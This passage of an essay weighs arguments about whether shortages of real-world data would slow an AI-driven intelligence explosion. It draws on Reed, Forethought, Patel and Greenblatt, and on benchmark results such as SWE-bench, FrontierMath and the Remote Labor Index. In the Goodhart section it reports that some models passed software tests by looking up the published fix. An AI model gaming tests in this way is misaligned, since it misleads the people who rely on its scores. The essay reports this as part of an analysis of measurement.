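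The usual reply is that better algorithms will need less data. A learner that becomes 1,000 times more efficient can learn as much from 1,000 examples as it used to learn from a million, but it still learns nothing from zero examples. Few jobs have no data, though. Most have manuals, textbooks and emails, and a very good learner might learn much more from those than today's models do. New employees do, although they also have colleagues who correct them.

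### When the test becomes the target

A company could try to simulate the missing work. Reed first objects that, under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote the original version in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, in which a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

Suppose a lab tests 1,000 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. If the test's errors vary as much as the versions' real abilities, about half of the winner's lead over the average is luck, so the lab makes only about half as much progress as the scores suggest. It does worse if the search finds ways to increase the error, as when Xiaomi's models passed software tests by looking up the published fix.

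Reed's evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test of software repair. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass its automatic grading, and he says models can score higher without producing more work that maintainers would accept. If this happens in programming, a lab can hardly tell from a test alone whether its next model would be better at winning elections.

Reed's other objection is more speculative and draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want through their choices in a market. Until they choose, that information doesn't exist anywhere, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not supply it. Reed compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a 12-hour board game. He plans for weeks, but by about the fifth minute the other players have made his plan useless.

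Preferences of this kind are like the hidden cells in Finzi and colleagues' experiment, which no amount of computation could reveal. But past choices help a lot in predicting future ones, so imperfect simulations of customers could still be useful. Human entrepreneurs can't see unrevealed preferences either, and an AI could outperform them by guessing better and correcting its mistakes faster. Reed's point is strongest against an AI that has no contact with the world outside its data centre.

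He concludes that progress in most fields other than coding will have to wait until AI does real work across the economy and customers share the resulting data. He makes an exception for some marketing, communications and legal work, where an AI company can be its own customer. A company could also build factories and have the workers wear cameras, but that would be slow and expensive.

### How much data a model needs

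Dwarkesh Patel reaches a related view by comparing models with people. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words or word fragments by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many.

Larger models need somewhat less data, but they can't close this gap. Researchers often describe a model's error with the formula

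loss = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data and the other letters are constants. Making N infinite removes the middle term but leaves the data term unchanged. Patel calculates that, for a model with a sensible balance of size and data, infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed for the same loss only about tenfold. With current methods, then, compute can replace data up to a point and no further. People show that much better methods are possible.

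Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, also tried to separate the effects of data and model design. In an experiment published by the Dwarkesh Podcast, they trained small models using combinations of public designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newest text and design cut it by a factor of only about 15, not the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give. The training runs were tiny, and Patel and Han think design may matter more in large ones, partly because better designs make large runs possible.

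The result supports a point Reed takes from two other writers. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. If they are right, learning algorithms have improved more slowly than the usual figures suggest.

But "better data" in Patel and Han's experiment mostly meant better filtering of text from the same public web crawl. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, pointed out to them that automated researchers could do this kind of work by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. So the experiment shows that data matters a lot, but not that a lab has to get it from the outside world. However, filtering can't keep improving a fixed stock of text forever.

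In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) thinks the outside world is essential for learning jobs. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel answers that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for every such task in every laboratory. He expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI agents learn on many different jobs and bring what they learn back to a shared model. He also expects diminishing returns, because the millionth AI consultant would rarely see anything important that the others had missed.

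In the same essay, Patel thought it very implausible that AI researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to create that ability. By August 2026 he was less sure. After the debate in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he wrote that Greenblatt had made a good case that automated research could bring several years of AI progress in a single year. His main remaining doubt was whether skill at tasks a lab can simulate would carry over to tasks it can't, such as running a business.

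### Learning algorithms and trained networks

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) responds to this kind of argument. It accepts that today's methods would need an enormous number of examples from every job, but argues that in a software intelligence explosion, AI researchers would develop a far more efficient learning algorithm before AI learned those jobs.

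Forethought answers by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master either game. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was designed to process text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Evidence that trained models generalise badly is therefore only weak evidence that a new learning algorithm would too.

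A lab would also have real problems to learn from while it looked for such an algorithm, because its own research is a real workplace to which it has complete access. If AI is bad at some research task, the lab can study what goes wrong, write tests for the task and build an environment to practise it in. Human experts can help until AI has clearly surpassed them.

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage:

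| What is short | Example | Expected effect on a software intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity: more data like the data a lab already has | More encyclopedia articles | Not significant |
| Quality: better demonstrations of the same skills | An expert's full solution to a hard problem | Slower progress above the best human level |
| Coverage: skills that are missing from the data | How to operate a factory machine | Slower progress when AI invents new methods |

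Reed is mainly concerned with coverage, which is close to environmental diversity for a searcher. Forethought dismisses concerns about the quantity of data because better software, by definition, achieves the same capability with less compute and data, and because researchers can reuse data in every experiment.

The problem with quality is what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, the level of the best data that a lab can easily get from human experts or from things people have made. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build example financial models. Above the ceiling, there is nobody to copy, but an AI could think for a long time to produce a better demonstration than usual and train its successor on that, or set tasks that are easier to check than to solve. Forethought thinks these methods would work but cost more than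 copying experts.

The coverage problem, or "paradigm tax", is that AI may have too little material to learn from when it invents a new method. AI may match human researchers overall while still learning new ideas far less efficiently than they do. It can work with the transformer partly because people have written many tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a few AI-written papers will not make up for it. A successful discovery could therefore push AI back below the human level at research. The lab could generate many examples of the new method in use or avoid unfamiliar methods, but either choice would slow it down.

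Forethought would be surprised if these problems made an explosion take more than twice as long. It is less confident about the period before one begins. Automating AI research may require practice at tasks for which few records exist, such as judging which experiments are worth running, and Forethought accepts that this could cause a significant delay. Reed emphasizes the same point in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, where he says that AI needs data to master research in the first place.

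### A handicap or a waiting time

Forethought uses a simple calculation to argue that progress would still accelerate. Suppose AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a lack of human data made each step 50% longer, they would take six months and 1.5 months, so the second step would still be four times as fast as the first.

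This works if the lack of data lengthens every step by the same factor. Reed thinks AI has to learn from the world in "serial time", with each round of experience following the last, which suggests a different kind of delay. A drug trial or a product launch doesn't get shorter because the researchers think faster. The table compares the two kinds of delay for a series of improvements that would otherwise each take half as long as the one before.

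| Months needed for each improvement | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage of data | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 23.25 |
| Every step waits three months for real results | 11 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 30.5 |

In the last row, the steps still get shorter, but none can take less than three months. Progress speeds up at first and then approaches a steady pace.

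Forethought's conclusion could also fail if the handicap grew. With r at 1.2, the central estimate from computer vision, each doubling of software efficiency takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. A handicap that grew by more than about 12% per doubling would cancel this acceleration. Forethought argues that the handicap should stay the same, because every new method arrives without a body of human writing about it. That seems reasonable if the new methods are equally unfamiliar, but it is less clear if each one is further from anything in the human record than the last.

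Whether the waiting time matters depends on when AI has to wait. If it can improve its learning algorithm entirely inside the data centre, it might need to wait for real results only at the end, when it learns particular jobs. But if it has to try each new algorithm on real jobs to find out whether it is better, it has to wait in every round.

### Can a lab recognise a better learner?

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a lab can find and verify a much better learning algorithm without a wide range of real problems. Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell which of two algorithms was better without a diverse set of real problems. Forethought proposes that the researchers develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, such as mathematics and coding, and then test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government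 computer systems. They would add a few real-world tasks and keep revising the algorithm until it worked on the new tasks too.

AlphaZero and the transformer only partly support Forethought's argument. AlphaZero's algorithm worked for several games, but all of them had exact rules and clear winners. The transformer also worked for images and sound, where researchers already had plenty of data and could measure the results. Neither example shows that people can identify a good algorithm for work where success is hard to measure.

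Forethought's best example resembles the one Yudkowsky used against Christiano. Human brains evolved for life on the savanna and also work for abstract mathematics and every modern job, so a learning algorithm can work on tasks very different from those it developed on. But evolution tested human brains in the physical world, among other people with their own plans, and people later applied the same abilities to orderly subjects such as mathematics. A lab that relied on digital tasks would need an algorithm developed on orderly problems to work in the physical world and among people.

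On the other hand, AI-run research may not need a very wide variety of problems. When Bowei He and colleagues trained models to repair software, each doubling of the number of code bases helped less than the last. Forethought's tasks would differ far more than code bases do, and an algorithm that worked on all of them would be unlikely to fail on most office jobs. The software repair experiment varied the models' training data, though, so it is only indirect evidence about choosing algorithms.

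Small improvements to training methods already pass this kind of test. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI system search for ways to train a small language model better. According to Fortune (2026), it found 20 changes, and when Karpathy applied them to a somewhat larger model, they sped up its training by 11%. Neither step used data from the wider economy. But both models learned the same kind of task, and METR (2026) warns that agents may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms of the leading labs.

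Greenblatt thinks most AI research is easy to check, because a lab can see whether a change has made training faster even when the gain is only half of what it wanted. He expects the hardest part to be decisions about the largest experiments, which researchers can try only a few times. To teach AI to learn on the job, he would train it in many environments that force it to work out an unfamiliar situation quickly. He sees early signs of this ability in programming. He estimates that after an hour with a large codebase, an AI can understand it about as well as a person does after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years.

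In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel argues that this isn't enough for whole jobs. He imagines a series of students who have never played the saxophone. Each has one session and leaves written notes for the next. However good the notes become, every student is still a beginner. An agent that can only leave itself notes between sessions has the same problem, and Patel thinks it needs a way to keep what it has learned.

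### Data that companies may not share

Even an excellent learner would need some examples from each job. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Reed suspects this would only be a start. He told Transformer the first attempt wouldn't work, and researchers would then need time to learn how to use the new kind of data.

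Companies may also refuse to share the knowledge that gives them an advantage. Forethought gives the example of three companies that each earn $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the company that held out has the only scarce input and takes $4 of that. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, down from $2. If all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and would earn more by holding out. A deal that would benefit everyone can therefore fail.

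Forethought thinks companies could avoid this by letting an AI learn from their data on the condition that nobody else may use the result. Once one firm in a competitive industry did so, its rivals would find it hard to refuse. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. That is possible, but thousands of firms would have to reach agreements quickly, which depends on more than how good the AI is.

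Greenblatt doubts that AI needs all these skills to transform the world. Someone who arrived in the 18th century able to build steamships and telegraphs would not have needed to be good at parliamentary politics. Similarly, AI that was extremely good at designing chips, robots and factories could change the economy without being a good negotiator. AI would then have fewer jobs to learn, but it would still need real-world feedback, because a chip factory is hard to simulate.

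### Mathematics and freelance work

If Reed is right, AI should improve fastest where computers can check the answers and more slowly in work that people have to judge. The *Remote Labor Index* is a good test of the second kind of work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as the paid professional's. In October 2025 the best agent did this on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

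FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, is at the other extreme. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts from October. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

Scores for a single model make the contrast clearer. The first figure below comes from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*; the second from another version of that announcement; and the third from Anthropic's announcement.

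| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Type of work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | Mathematics with exact answers | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks on a computer | 72.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects that people judge | about 21% |

Reed would expect this order, but the scores aren't on a common scale. A second professional wouldn't match the first on every freelance project, so the highest realistic score there may be well below 100%. Ease of checking doesn't fully explain the order either, because Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering, where tests can also check much of the work.

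Forethought's side can point to how fast the score on freelance work improved: it rose more than 16-fold in 13 months. The odds of success rose 27-fold, from one success for every 39 failures to seven for every ten failures. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the score would reach 94% around the end of 2027, a little over a year after FrontierMath did. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and the last projects may be much harder than the rest, but messy work does not seem to be decades behind math.

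Reed can answer that this progress did not happen in an isolated data centre. AI companies' spending on outside data has risen over the past two years to billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer, and customers were using the models for real work throughout. The gains may have come from the contact with the economy that he considers necessary. The index also covers projects with a finished product that someone can inspect, and does not test whether an AI can keep a client for five years or run a company at a profit.

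So the record counts against a strong version of Reed's view, in which work without exact answers hardly improves. No leading lab has tried relying on its own problems, so the record does not show what would happen if one had to.

### Tests that would separate them

An AI company could get closer to an answer by leaving one occupation out of its models' training. It would remove all demonstrations and practice tasks from, say, insurance claims handling, then give each new model the same small set of real cases to learn from. Forethought would expect the number of cases needed to fall sharply as learning algorithms improved. If Reed is right, the number would fall much more slowly than one would expect from progress in mathematics and coding.

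The company could also rank ten candidate learning algorithms by how well they learn unfamiliar digital tasks, then rank them again by how well they do on real jobs. If the two rankings largely agreed, a lab could choose between algorithms using digital tasks alone, but otherwise every round of improvement would need a real trial.

Spending on human experts is a less direct sign. Patel took AI companies' purchases of environments for particular office skills as evidence that they expect their models to generalise poorly. The companies may instead buy them because teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it on the job, an explanation Patel accepts for tools such as web browsers. But if models became much better learners, a company should need fewer expert hours for each new skill, even if its total spending kept rising because it was teaching more skills.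 Good experts are currently scarce. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for several leading labs, told Transformer that the supply of top specialists in attacks on AI systems is limited.
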